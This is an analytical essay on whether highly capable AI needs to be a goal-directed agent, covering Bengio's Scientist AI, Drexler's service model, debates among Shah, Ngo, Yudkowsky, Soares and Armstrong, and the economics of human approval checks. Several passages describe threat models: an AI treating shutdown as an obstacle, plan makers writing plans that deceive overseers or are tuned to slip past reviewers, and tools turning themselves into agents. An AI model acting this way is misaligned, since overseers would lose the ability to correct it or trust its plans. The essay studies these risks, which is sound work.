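Many of these gains appear in tasks where the system only gives advice. Yu and Yang's group found that training a four-billion-parameter model to reason with tools could make it outperform 32-billion-parameter models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming problems. Each of these tasks, like the research questions that Sun and colleagues used, produces an answer that a person can use or ignore. A system that only advises can therefore have these gains if it is allowed to run code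 or search while preparing its answer, and it can stop when the answer is finished.

These scores come from models that still had their tools, so they don't show how much of the improvement would remain in an adviser that isn't allowed to use any. The AliceAI comparison tested the reverse and found that skill at standalone reasoning didn't make a model good at acting. An adviser that has never learned from records of multi-step work would probably also give worse advice about it, just as someone who has only read about accounting may miss what goes wrong at month-end.

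*From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly judges that, in the long run, AI may not strictly need to be an agent to exceed human performance, although practical pressure favours autonomy.

### A predictor without goals

Scientist AI is the most developed current proposal for building highly capable AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part of the system generates theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it to do research, check the actions of other AI systems, and design safer successors. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build it.

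Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training data separate facts from things people have said. If a company announces that its drug works, the data record only that the company made the announcement, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the drug works. Training rewards it for explaining a fixed set of past data and never for what happens after somebody uses its answers. This property, which they call *consequence-invariance*, removes the incentive that the traffic predictor had.

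Ordinary code around the Predictor does any acting. Before releasing an answer, the code checks how much releasing it would raise the chance of certain harms compared with saying nothing, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. In the terms used here, this is a composition of bounded calls with fixed connections.

Bengio and his colleagues argue that such a predictor can also design experiments, so that science doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning. The usual measure of an experiment's value is its expected information gain:

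gain = *H*(result) − the average of *H*(result) if we knew which hypothesis was true.

*H* is uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no result, it is 1 when both outcomes are equally likely, about 0.47 when one has a 10% chance, and 0 when the result is certain. In the antibiotic example, knowing the lowest working dose would make the result of testing any dose certain, so the gain from a test equals the *H* of its result. Dose 512 has a 50% chance of working, so testing it gains 1 bit. Dose 102 has a 10% chance, so testing it gains about 0.47 bits. Tossing a coin gains 0, because the toss would be just as uncertain if we knew the lowest working dose. A short program could get these probabilities from a predictor, rank the possible tests by gain and reproduce the ten-test search.

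### Can it learn causes?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that a system that can't act will always trail systems that explore, because correlations alone don't identify causes. Suppose 80 of 100 patients who took a drug recovered, and 50 of 100 who didn't take it recovered. The drug may work, or doctors may have given it mostly to patients with mild cases. Both explanations fit the records, and a million more records of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

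A commenter replied that causal assumptions are easy to find, since causes come before effects and people usually use causal language correctly. The post's author answered that a system relying on what people have already written would be indexing knowledge, not doing science.

The objection shows that somebody has to intervene, but not that the learner does. A randomised trial would distinguish between the two explanations of the drug's success, and a predictor can learn from the results no matter who ran the trial. If nobody has run one, the predictor can recommend it. Bengio made much the same reply in an interview with 80,000 Hours, and added that the system could learn practical skills from records of what any agent did and what happened next. The weak point in this plan, according to Gwern's essay, is that records of experts contain few of the foolish mistakes that experts avoid. A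 system that learns only from those records may therefore behave badly in situations where such mistakes occur, whereas a system that acts gets data on the mistakes by making them itself.

Another worry, familiar from the debate over Karnofsky's tool AI, is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and his co-authors say that their safety results don't rule this out. The results also don't cover misuse or honest errors, and they depend on assumptions about training. Bengio and his co-authors list requirements for the step that would sort raw text into facts and claims, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it.

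### What exists in late 2026

Nobody has yet shown that a Scientist AI can match a conventional model. LawZero's list of research in late November contained papers and an overview but no trained Predictor. In July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and test parts of the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from another AI system's action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

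LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists when Bengio gave the interview in April. He thought this was enough for a proof of concept that would train small models from scratch and further train larger existing ones. The mathematical guarantees apply only to models trained from scratch. He also expects the approach to make models more capable by having them reason in explicit steps that can be checked separately, but no experiment has tested this. Wiblin, who interviewed him, said that critics say the approach may arrive too late to matter.

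Bengio now plans to go beyond the goal-free predictor. After the guardrail, he wants to build an agent on the same principles, which would choose actions by estimating how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

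## Whether long-running goals need one persistent decision maker

The agent that Bengio wants to build would choose actions that serve a user's goal, and some goals take months to reach. Suppose a company has 26 weeks to replace its accounting software. Its plan could be ruined if the vendor discontinues the product, or if the only engineer who understands the old database resigns. If each week brings a 5% chance of a surprise that ruins the current plan, a company that never changes its plan has a 26% chance of finishing. If somebody can repair nine out of ten ruined plans, the chance rises to 88%.

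Nobody could write a plan for every case beforehand. Even if each week could go in only three ways, there would be about 2.5 trillion possible histories after 26 weeks. In a September 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that a goal can be simple but the world is complicated, so a set of rules that reached the goal in every situation would be unmanageably long. A person or system has to look at what has happened and steer back toward the goal, but it is less clear that one system has to stay in charge the whole time.

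### Steering and "wanting"

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that AI systems will come to "want" things as they get better at long tasks. He used "want" only to describe behaviour, meaning that a system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares thought the link between long tasks and wanting was almost a tautology, because long projects in an unpredictable world require this kind of persistence.

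The definition applies to a whole system, whatever is inside it. One of Soares's examples is a chess program that steers the game to checkmate however its opponent plays. Such a program can be a function that takes in the position and returns a move, with no memory of its earlier moves. Each move could be computed on a different computer, and the program would still win. Although a chess game is long and has an opponent, it needs no persistent decision maker, because the board records nearly everything that matters and every move is chosen to bring about the same result.

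Soares added two claims that matter more for safety. The first is that a system may steer toward an outcome other than the one its developers trained it for, just as people invented birth control even though evolution selected them for having descendants. The second is that a system good at getting around obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

A commenter on the post objected that this uses "want" in two ways. If a model works around obstacles to whatever goal it is given, people control what it wants by changing the request. The usual arguments about danger depend on a goal that people can't change or can't see. Another commenter answered that such a model would still want things in Soares's sense, and that whether people can see and control its wants is a separate question. That seems right, so it matters where the goal is stored. A goal in a text file that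 anyone can edit is much less worrying than one that training has spread through a model's parameters.

There is little experimental evidence connecting long-running goals to a persistent decision maker. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that models develop persistence, dexterity and adaptability before they succeed at long tasks. Models' scores on a simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. But stronger models tend to do better on every test, so the correlation may reflect general ability. Software bugs also seldom take months to fix, so SWE-bench is weak evidence about long-running goals.

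### A plan maker and a plan executor

In 2019, while discussing Drexler's report, Shah suggested splitting a long task between two bounded services. A plan maker thinks for an hour and returns a plan. A plan executor takes a plan in progress and carries out the next step. Shah thought the pair would be generally intelligent but wouldn't have the subgoals people worry about in an agent, such as self-preservation.

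This pair could start replacing the accounting software, but it would get stuck in week 9, when the executor's next step is to install a product that no longer exists. It needs a third part, which can be a very short program that stores the goal and a record of progress, runs the executor, and sends the goal and the record back to the plan maker whenever a step fails. The program makes no difficult decisions, but the whole system now returns to the same goal after every setback. It therefore wants the goal in Soares's sense, even though each of its parts finishes and stops.

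A long-running goal can be achieved without a persistent decision maker, but the quality of the result depends on the record. Suppose two vendors are equally good, and every week a new plan maker picks one without knowing the previous choice. The company will switch vendors about half the time, or 12 or 13 times in 26 weeks, and may never finish installing either system. A record showing that one system is half installed prevents this, because that system is now quicker to finish. But a plan maker may still undo an earlier choice if nobody wrote down the reason for it. For example, an earlier plan maker may have avoided the cheaper vendor because of something its salesman said on the phone.

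The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem relied on their shared graph in much the same way, but Lean flagged failed steps immediately. A company may not find out that its new software is wrong until it tries to close the books.

Shared records also weaken one of Ngo's hopes for safety. In 2021 he imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments that last hours or days. It would reason very well over that period but forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that limiting how far back a system can look was one of the obvious tactics for reducing danger, but that it could fail if anything the system still sees carries information about earlier events. The plan in progress is meant to carry that information, so a series of workers that each forget what they were doing after a day could still pursue one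 goal for six months.

### What the plan may contain

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, replied to Shah that limiting how long a plan maker runs doesn't limit what its plan can do. If somebody asks for a plan to cure cancer, the plan maker could in an hour produce one that would cause human extinction and that includes steps for deceiving anyone who might interfere. A person who read the plan could reject it, but Dai was imagining developers in a hurry, who would skip the work of making plans readable and have the plan maker write them directly for machines.

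Shah admitted that he had said the wrong thing. The dangerous subgoals could still exist, but they were now "one level up", in the plan instead of in the service that wrote it. He felt that this made them easier to deal with, though he couldn't say why at first. His later reasons were that nobody had trained the whole system toward a single long-term goal, and that people could read the plan, or a model of human approval could check it, before anything happened.

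Ngo raised a similar possibility with Yudkowsky, a system that writes plans for people to look at but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that the danger lies in the planning itself, because a powerful search for ways to reach an outcome can find harmful ones no matter who follows them. If a system designs nanomachines, for example, he saw no obvious difference in safety between sending the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and having a person retype them into an email. Soares, the moderator, suggested that describing a plan that would work is still different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous system. The short program that keeps calling the plan maker is close to being that command.

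This argument is about extraordinary plans. Shah (2022), summarising the conversation in his newsletter, wrote that Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from AI systems that produce "high-impact, world-rewriting plans". Yudkowsky said that the danger depends on how hard the system has to work to find the plan, and that a program that just prints "go save the world" is perfectly safe. Reading the plan should catch most problems with an ordinary project, such as changing accounting software.

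Inspection may fail for harder problems. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* raises two doubts: people may not recognise a bad plan when they see one, and they may have to read a great many plans to find a good one, because most possible plans don't work. Inspection is even less reliable if the plan maker searches for plans that get past the reviewers. Suppose reviewers miss one harmful plan in 100. A harmful plan submitted by accident then has a 1% chance of approval. If the plan maker instead tries 500 variations against an accurate model of the reviewers, and their mistakes are independent, it has a 99% chance of finding one that they would approve. Shah's reply therefore works only if nobody trains the plan maker mainly on whether people accept its plans.

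Ngo hoped training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on managing the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time on how to kill the operators.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that AI tools asked how to reach a goal should very often come up with the troubling plan of turning themselves into agents with that goal. He reasoned that a tool looks for the best way to use its owner's resources, which include the tool itself, and that the tool may be smarter than anyone on the staff. Making it an agent is therefore the best plan for almost any goal, and the smarter the tool, the better the plan. The plan could do this implicitly, by copying the tool's software into an agent as a side effect or by having people consult the tool constantly and always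 follow its advice.

A commenter doubted that the tool would have any reason to be sneaky. If asked for the most efficient way to cure cancer, it might well recommend removing its restrictions, but it would do so openly, and the owner could refuse. Armstrong also assumes that running the tool as an agent works much better than calling it again after each setback. Otherwise, the owner would gain little from his plan.

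### When a composition is itself an agent

The short program in the software example only passes messages between services, while Ngo's overseer in *Comments on CAIS* would do the planning itself. If developers train an overseer like this on the results of months-long projects, they are building the open-ended agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

Developers could train an AI for a long-running goal by rating its work along the way. A commenter on Soares's post imagined a six-month objective for which a person reviews each hour of the AI's work and rates how much it seems to help. If the AI works around the clock, that gives about 4,400 ratings instead of one final result. The AI would learn to do what the reviewer expects to help, and only the reviewer would hold the long-term aim. This would probably reduce quality somewhat, because an action that looks foolish but turns out brilliantly would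 get a low rating.

Drexler's main argument that a collection of services need not become one agent comes from the theory of rational choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising its expected *utility*, a single score for how good each outcome is. Drexler pointed out that a service can meet these conditions trivially, since one that acts only once can't contradict itself. But services that are each consistent don't have to be consistent as a group.

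For example, suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C, and rank them ABC, BCA and CAB from best to worst. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever plan the group is following, a majority would rather switch, so no single score can describe the group's preferences. Drexler also noted that a client can choose between competing services, an option that disappears if we treat the group as a single agent. He added that fixed functions can't negotiate with one another, so they can't adapt their behaviour to collude.

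The voting example also shows why this argument doesn't settle the question for long tasks. A company whose advisers voted like this every week would never finish replacing its software. Any collection of services that reliably finishes six-month projects must have some way to stop switching back and forth between plans, and during the project it then behaves much like one decision maker. Drexler can accept this as long as the project ends and people choose the next one.

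Whether a composition counts as an agent depends on what happens when its route is blocked.

| System working on the software change | Finds a new route after a setback? | Is the composition an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| A program that runs a fixed list of steps | no | no |
| A plan maker called once, then an executor | no | no |
| The same pair, with a program that calls the plan maker again after each failure | yes | yes |
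| The same, but a person must approve each new plan | yes, with permission | partly |
| Managers who call separate services when they need them | yes | no, the managers do the steering |

A further test is to change the stored goal. In the third system, an engineer can replace "install the new software" with "restore the old software", and everything the system does afterwards should serve the new goal. If the system keeps working toward the original goal, either the record of progress or the services themselves contain an aim that is not in the file.

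Drexler wrote that, because evolution produced powerful agents from lesser systems, the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour "must be a real concern". Suppose a program sends more work to services whose clients come back. Services that do excellent work get more of it, but so do services that store their results in a format only they can read. After enough rounds, the collection will be full of services that are hard to leave, as if it were trying to keep its clients, though inspecting each service would reveal no such aim. Drexler expected perverse interactions like this to be routine, so researchers would have experience with them before they became dangerous. He also called for more study of how to avoid agent-like behaviour.

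### Competence requires a model of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of a separate argument, that any system good at reaching many goals must have learned how its world works. In the paper's setting, the world has a finite number of states, and the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of up to *n* sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

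Richens and colleagues showed that the choices of such an agent reveal the probabilities of its world. If an action leads to a particular state with probability *P*, an observer can estimate *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

When *P* = 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most 24 percentage points for goals of up to 11 sub-goals, 7.5 points for up to 101, and 2.4 points for up to 1,001.

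The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which it prefers. Suppose a robot has to use a sticky button that works 70% of the time. A researcher picks a number *k* and has the robot turn left or right before pressing the button 100 times. After turning left, it succeeds if the button works at most *k* times. After turning right, it succeeds if the button works more than *k* times. A competent robot turns right when *k* is small and left when *k* is large, switching at about *k* = 70. The researcher can therefore infer how reliable the button is from the robot's choices, even if no part of the robot contains a list of probabilities.

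The theorem also applies to compositions of services. Richens and colleagues define an agent as any rule that turns a history and a goal into an action, whatever its architecture, so the plan maker, the executor and the program between them count as one agent. If the composition is competent at many long goals, it must contain a world model, but that model could be split between services, with one modelling buttons and another modelling doors. A second theorem shows that an agent that is good only at goals for the next state need not contain a world model, and a plan executor could be such an agent. Drexler's collection includes services dedicated to predicting the outcomes of actions, so it would not be surprising if it contained a world model.

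In the theorem, the agent also receives each goal from outside, so the result shows that competence needs knowledge but isn't evidence that competent systems have goals of their own.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the world's state and to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do. The estimates are somewhat worse for random agents. With the same 10% failure rate and goals of 201 sub-goals, the possible error rises from about 5 points to about 8. The failure rate must also be below 50%. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right, and then does its best, succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as it would with the best choice. A robot allowed a 50% failure rate could therefore answer every question by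 tossing a coin and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent only at goals with two alternatives, a much smaller set than in the original theorem.

Both papers assume that the world's probabilities never change and that every state is reachable from every other. The first assumption fails when an opponent learns, and the second fails when a company goes bankrupt and can't return to where it started. The theorems are therefore least informative about the hostile, irreversible situations where a persistent decision maker seems most useful.

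### Fast tasks and opponents

Passing work between services takes time, which matters little in a project measured in weeks but can matter a great deal during a cyberattack. If the situation has a 1% chance of changing each second, a plan based on information five seconds old is out of date about 5% of the time, and one based on information a minute old about 45%. Shah's plan maker would be useless here because it takes an hour.

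The need for fast reactions is a reason to give quick decisions to a fast component, but not to put everything in one agent. According to Shah's summary, Drexler's approach was to leave important strategic decisions to people and delegate tactical ones that need fast reactions to services. Waymo's system divides driving in a similar way, with a separate component for quick reactions. A single large model that considered everything before each movement could easily be slower. The slowest part of most combined systems is a person who has to approve something, which gives companies a reason to remove that person.

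Opponents make delays more harmful because they can choose when to act. If an attacker learns that a plan maker runs at the start of each hour, they can strike at five past, when the next plan is almost an hour away. The defender can run the plan maker whenever something changes, which takes more computation, or let the executor depart from the plan, which makes it more of a decision maker.

Opponents can also exploit the way a task is divided. Suppose six copies of a payment service each approve anything under $10,000 without further checks. A thief can send a $9,000 invoice to each and collect $54,000, although no copy saw anything unusual. Bernstein and colleagues' theorem about two controllers with separate observations suggests that the best defence for such a group may be very hard to find, but a good one is easy here, because a seventh service could add up the payments to each recipient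 before any money leaves. Somebody has to think of adding that service before the attack, whereas one agent that read all six invoices might notice the pattern by itself.

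## Why companies build agents even where services would do

One more payment service would stop the thief with the six invoices, but a manager may still prefer to buy an agent to avoid writing and maintaining the extra rule. Even when services can do a job, an agent can be more profitable because of the costs around the work, such as writing specifications and waiting for people to check results. Saving 5% doesn't make an agent required in any of the four senses, but it may decide what most companies build. Drexler's hope that people will decline to build risky agents depends on those decisions.

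### Buying the steps or hiring for the job

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because buying each piece of work from somebody else has costs beyond the price. The buyer has to find a supplier, describe the work, agree on terms and check what arrives. Economists now call these transaction costs, and work moves inside a company when they exceed the cost of managing it there. An employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits, so the company doesn't have to negotiate a new contract whenever something unexpected comes up.

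Using a bounded service is like outsourcing work, even when the company runs the service itself, because somebody must specify what goes in, what comes out and what counts as correct. Suppose a month-end close has 40 steps, and a developer paid $60 an hour needs two hours to specify and test a service for each. The services would cost $4,800 to set up. If an agent could do the close from instructions that took the developer ten hours to write, it would save the company $4,200. Over five years of monthly closes, that is only $70 a month, so a small advantage in accuracy would justify the services. For a one-time job, the saving could easily be the deciding factor.

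Coase's argument doesn't imply that one worker should do everything, since a company that brings work inside still divides it among employees. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, apply the same reasoning to the boundaries of a job. A broad job needs a worker with many skills, who is expensive, while narrow jobs need a handoff at every boundary. Better AI makes broad jobs cheaper by taking over steps that needed special skills, but it can also make handoffs easier, so they conclude that it could make jobs broader or narrower.

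The choice between agents and services is uncertain for a similar reason. A general model already has most of the skills, which removes one reason to divide its work. But it can also draft a service's specification and tests in minutes. If that cut the setup time per service from two hours to five minutes, the 40 services would cost $200 to set up.

### The price of an approval

In a supervised system, the people who approve the work may cost more than the software. Suppose a person takes three minutes to approve each of the 40 steps, again at $60 an hour. Each approval costs $3, and the whole job costs $120 in approvals. If 1% of steps are wrong and a check catches 80% of those, a check prevents an error 0.8% of the time. It pays only if 0.008 times the loss from an uncaught error is more than $3, which means a loss of more than $375. In general,

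break-even loss = cost of a check / (error rate × share of errors caught).

A check would be worth its cost on a large supplier payment but not on a $40 taxi fare. If only three of the 40 steps are payments, the company can check those three for $9 and leave the rest unchecked.

The 80% figure may be too high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which used to ask permission before each action by default. Partway through each session, the researchers changed one request to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The table shows the break-even loss for a $3 check at both catch rates, with the second column rounded.

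| Share of steps that are wrong | Check catches 80% of errors | Check catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $375 | $2,200 |
| 0.1% | $3,750 | $22,000 |
| 0.01% | $37,500 | $220,000 |

Each time the error rate falls tenfold, an error must cause ten times the loss before checking for it saves money, so a company that considers only costs will stop checking more and more kinds of steps.

People who click through requests probably don't spend three minutes on each, though. A three-second click costs five cents. Even if it catches only 13.6% of errors, at a 1% error rate it pays for itself once an error would cost more than about $37. Careless approval can therefore be worth having when there is nothing better. But Anthropic had an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding the testers' refusals would have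 raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it sells the agent and benefits when it runs without interruption. People may also be more careful with their own code than these testers were, but they would have to be far more careful to add much to the automated check.

Companies give more important decisions to systems they trust, so an error can cost more even as errors become rarer, and this raises the value of a check. Liability raises it too. If a wrong step costs the company $200 and its customer $2,000, the check doesn't pay at a 1% error rate unless the company has to compensate the customer. If an auditor or a law requires a named person's approval, the check is valuable even if it catches no errors.

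### Steps that pay only together

The approval example treats each step separately, but a company can also let AI do several steps in a row and check only the result. Demirer and colleagues call such a run a chain. If a check of the final output takes time *t*, and the AI gets each step right with probability *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the expected human time for a chain of *n* steps is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ),

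because the AI repeats the whole chain until the person accepts the output. A longer chain fails more often, but adding a step doesn't add another check. Their example has three steps.

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check of AI's work | AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the company decides on each step separately, a person does the first two by hand and AI does the third, for a total of 35.4. If AI does all three, it succeeds on about a quarter of its attempts, so the person checks the final output 3.9 times on average, for a total of 15.6. AI does the second step even though a person could do it in about half the time it takes to supervise the AI there. Giving that step to a person would break the chain of AI steps, so somebody would also have to do or check the time-consuming first step.

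The order of the steps also matters. Suppose two steps suit AI fairly well (8 units of work by hand, 6 for a check, 70% success) and two suit it badly (6 by hand, 3.5 for a check, 30% success). If the two kinds alternate, doing everything by hand takes the least work, 28 units. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to 24.2. In this second arrangement, the company would still do both suitable steps by hand if AI's success rate on each rose from 50% to 60%, but it would hand both over at about 61%. Demirer and colleagues offer this as one reason why a new technology may add little for years and then a lot.

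The model assumes that a person can tell from the last output alone whether every earlier step was right. That is reasonable for a program that either runs or doesn't. But a month-end report with a wrong estimate in the middle can look normal, and then part of the time the chain saves is time people would have spent finding the mistake. The model also treats AI's failed attempts as free, which is nearly true when they take seconds.

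To test the model, Demirer and colleagues used a standard list of the tasks in more than 850 American occupations and data on which of those tasks people had used Claude for. Tasks done with AI were next to each other more often than expected by chance. Among similar tasks in different occupations, a task was four or five percentage points more likely to involve AI if a neighbouring task did. The researchers used a language model to guess the order of the tasks, but the clustering also appeared in a second dataset, which covered business processes whose order practitioners had recorded. Runs of consecutive AI tasks were short, averaging 1.45 tasks in the first dataset and 1.16 in the second, so people had hardly begun to hand long chains of tasks to AI.

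A related group of models starts from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In these models, the value of a product is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together. aleximas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer, for whom being mostly on the beat isn't good enough. If nine tasks have a quality of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.5, the product is worth 0.46. Making the first nine perfect raises that only to 0.5, while raising the tenth to 0.9 gives 0.82.

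In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add that a worker who no longer does some tasks can spend more time on the others and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the return from automating the next, so companies may have to automate several tasks together. Wages can rise under partial automation because the tasks that people still do become more valuable. This could make a company more or less likely to keep a human approver. If approval is the weakest step and a person is still the best available at it, improving the other steps makes that person more valuable. Once a machine does it better, those improvements also increase the gain from replacing the person.

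*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives a different reason for bundling tasks. Doing one task keeps a worker good at related ones. An accountant who never matches payments, for example, may get worse at noticing suspicious ones. Workers therefore go on doing some automated tasks to keep up their skills, so automating the first few tasks in a group adds little and automating the rest adds more.

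The gain in these models comes from removing the need for people between steps, which doesn't require one integrated agent. A chain of bounded services with nobody between them would get the same gain, minus whatever is lost in the handoffs. The models explain why companies want systems that run longer without a person, but they don't show that companies want a single system with its own continuing aim.

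### Whether competition removes the person who decides

Besides arguing that acting helps a system learn, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes an economic argument about speed. Gwern relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up most of the time. If AI spends one minute on each step of a 40-step job and a person spends three minutes approving each step, the job takes 160 minutes. Making the AI ten times faster cuts this only to 124 minutes. Without the approvals, the same improvement would cut the job from 40 minutes to four.

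Gwern expects people to become a source of errors as well as delay. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People's main remaining job was to prepare the openings. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

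*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds a similar turning point in a mathematical model of how people use advice. If a manager and an AI have both read the same sales report, and the manager treats the AI's opinion as independent confirmation, the manager counts the report twice. When people make this mistake, there is always a level of AI ability above which the AI decides better alone than the person does with its help. If the person and the AI know almost the same things, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is better than the person. Training people to recognise what the AI adds to their own knowledge would raise the level.

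Ngo applied the argument to chief executives. A company has no reason to keep one who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out. Ngo expected narrow systems to merge at that point into a single system that makes the decisions, possibly with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

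Drexler nevertheless expected the incentives to be weak. He argued in 2019 that general agents "offer no compelling value" because buyers care about the scope, quality, reliability and cost of what they get, and neither economic nor military competition calls for an agent with aims of its own. He still thought curiosity and long-standing ambition would probably lead people to build one unless somebody prevented them, and he worried particularly about agents built to maximise money.

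His division between fast decisions for machines and strategic ones for people was also a claim about competition. Speed wins in guiding missiles or trading shares, but strategic decisions allow more time, carry higher stakes and may involve disagreement about what counts as success. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one on instinct. People can also approve a strategy that includes instant responses, as with American nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades and which provides for immediate retaliation.

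The low cost of approvals supports Drexler here. If a company with $100 million in sales makes ten strategic decisions a year, and its executives spend 20 hours on each at $500 an hour, removing them from those decisions would save $100,000, or 0.1% of sales. Ngo's prediction therefore depends mostly on the quality of the decisions, and becomes plausible if executives regularly reject good advice and their competitors don't. In chess, it was soon clear when people had become a handicap, but a company may not know for years whether rejecting a merger was a mistake, and even then people may disagree.

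Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority unless someone forced them out, perhaps because they had lost the trust of others with more power. That exception leaves room for Ngo's scenario. Shareholders who saw AI-run companies earning more could force out an executive who insisted on making the decisions. People would still be in charge, but they would choose only the goal, and Ngo and Drexler both feared the goal "maximise shareholder value".

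### What companies have deployed

Most of the systems that companies had deployed as agents by 2025 were services by the definition used here. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 systems in use or in pilot trials, conducted between April and November of that year. Of the systems whose builders answered the question, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows that developers had laid out in advance. For example, one system that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, and only in an isolated test environment.

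Speed mattered less than Gwern's argument suggests. Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and only five of the 20 teams needed answers in real time. The other teams were mostly replacing work that had taken people much longer, so they still saved time even when they had to wait for an approval. Speed may matter more once a company's competitors have the same systems.

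Many teams also combined parts, as Drexler expected. In the survey, 59% of the systems used more than one model. Some sent easy subtasks to cheaper models, and some paired a general model with one built for chemistry. The teams interviewed said the cost of running even expensive models was negligible next to the wages of the doctors and engineers who used them. When that is so, halving the number of tokens matters less than saving the experts' time. Very large workloads were an exception, and one team had fine-tuned an open model to do infrastructure maintenance on its own hardware.

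Companies' reasons for keeping these systems short affect whether they will stay short. When developers ranked their main challenges, 38% put technical performance, which includes reliability, first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. A company that has people check a system because it makes mistakes has less reason to do so as the mistakes become rare, but a legal requirement for human approval remains. Drexler noted that law, regulation and institutional rules typically require human oversight in biomedical research, and much of finance has similar rules. Pan and colleagues think that human oversight may last as a deliberate design choice, but the developers' ranking suggests that most of it was a response to unreliable models.

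Restrictions on access could stay in place longer, because they don't take up anybody's time. In the survey, 69% of the systems retrieved confidential data. Some teams gave their agents read-only access, or only the permissions of the employee using them. These restrictions limit the damage from an attack or an error, even when the task is open-ended and however many steps the system takes.

The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events for agent developers, so the percentages are rough. The percentages also describe systems built on models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. The clearest change since then has been in programming. Anthropic reports that coding agents now work on more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025, and that the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool.

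Those users give up approvals as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so many of them had switched from approving each action to stepping in when something looked wrong. The typical turn still lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

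For developers who build their own systems on Claude, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of actions, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. If errors on complex tasks cost more, a company following the break-even formula would instead involve people more often in those tasks. But approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and people may then give up checks that would have saved more than they cost.

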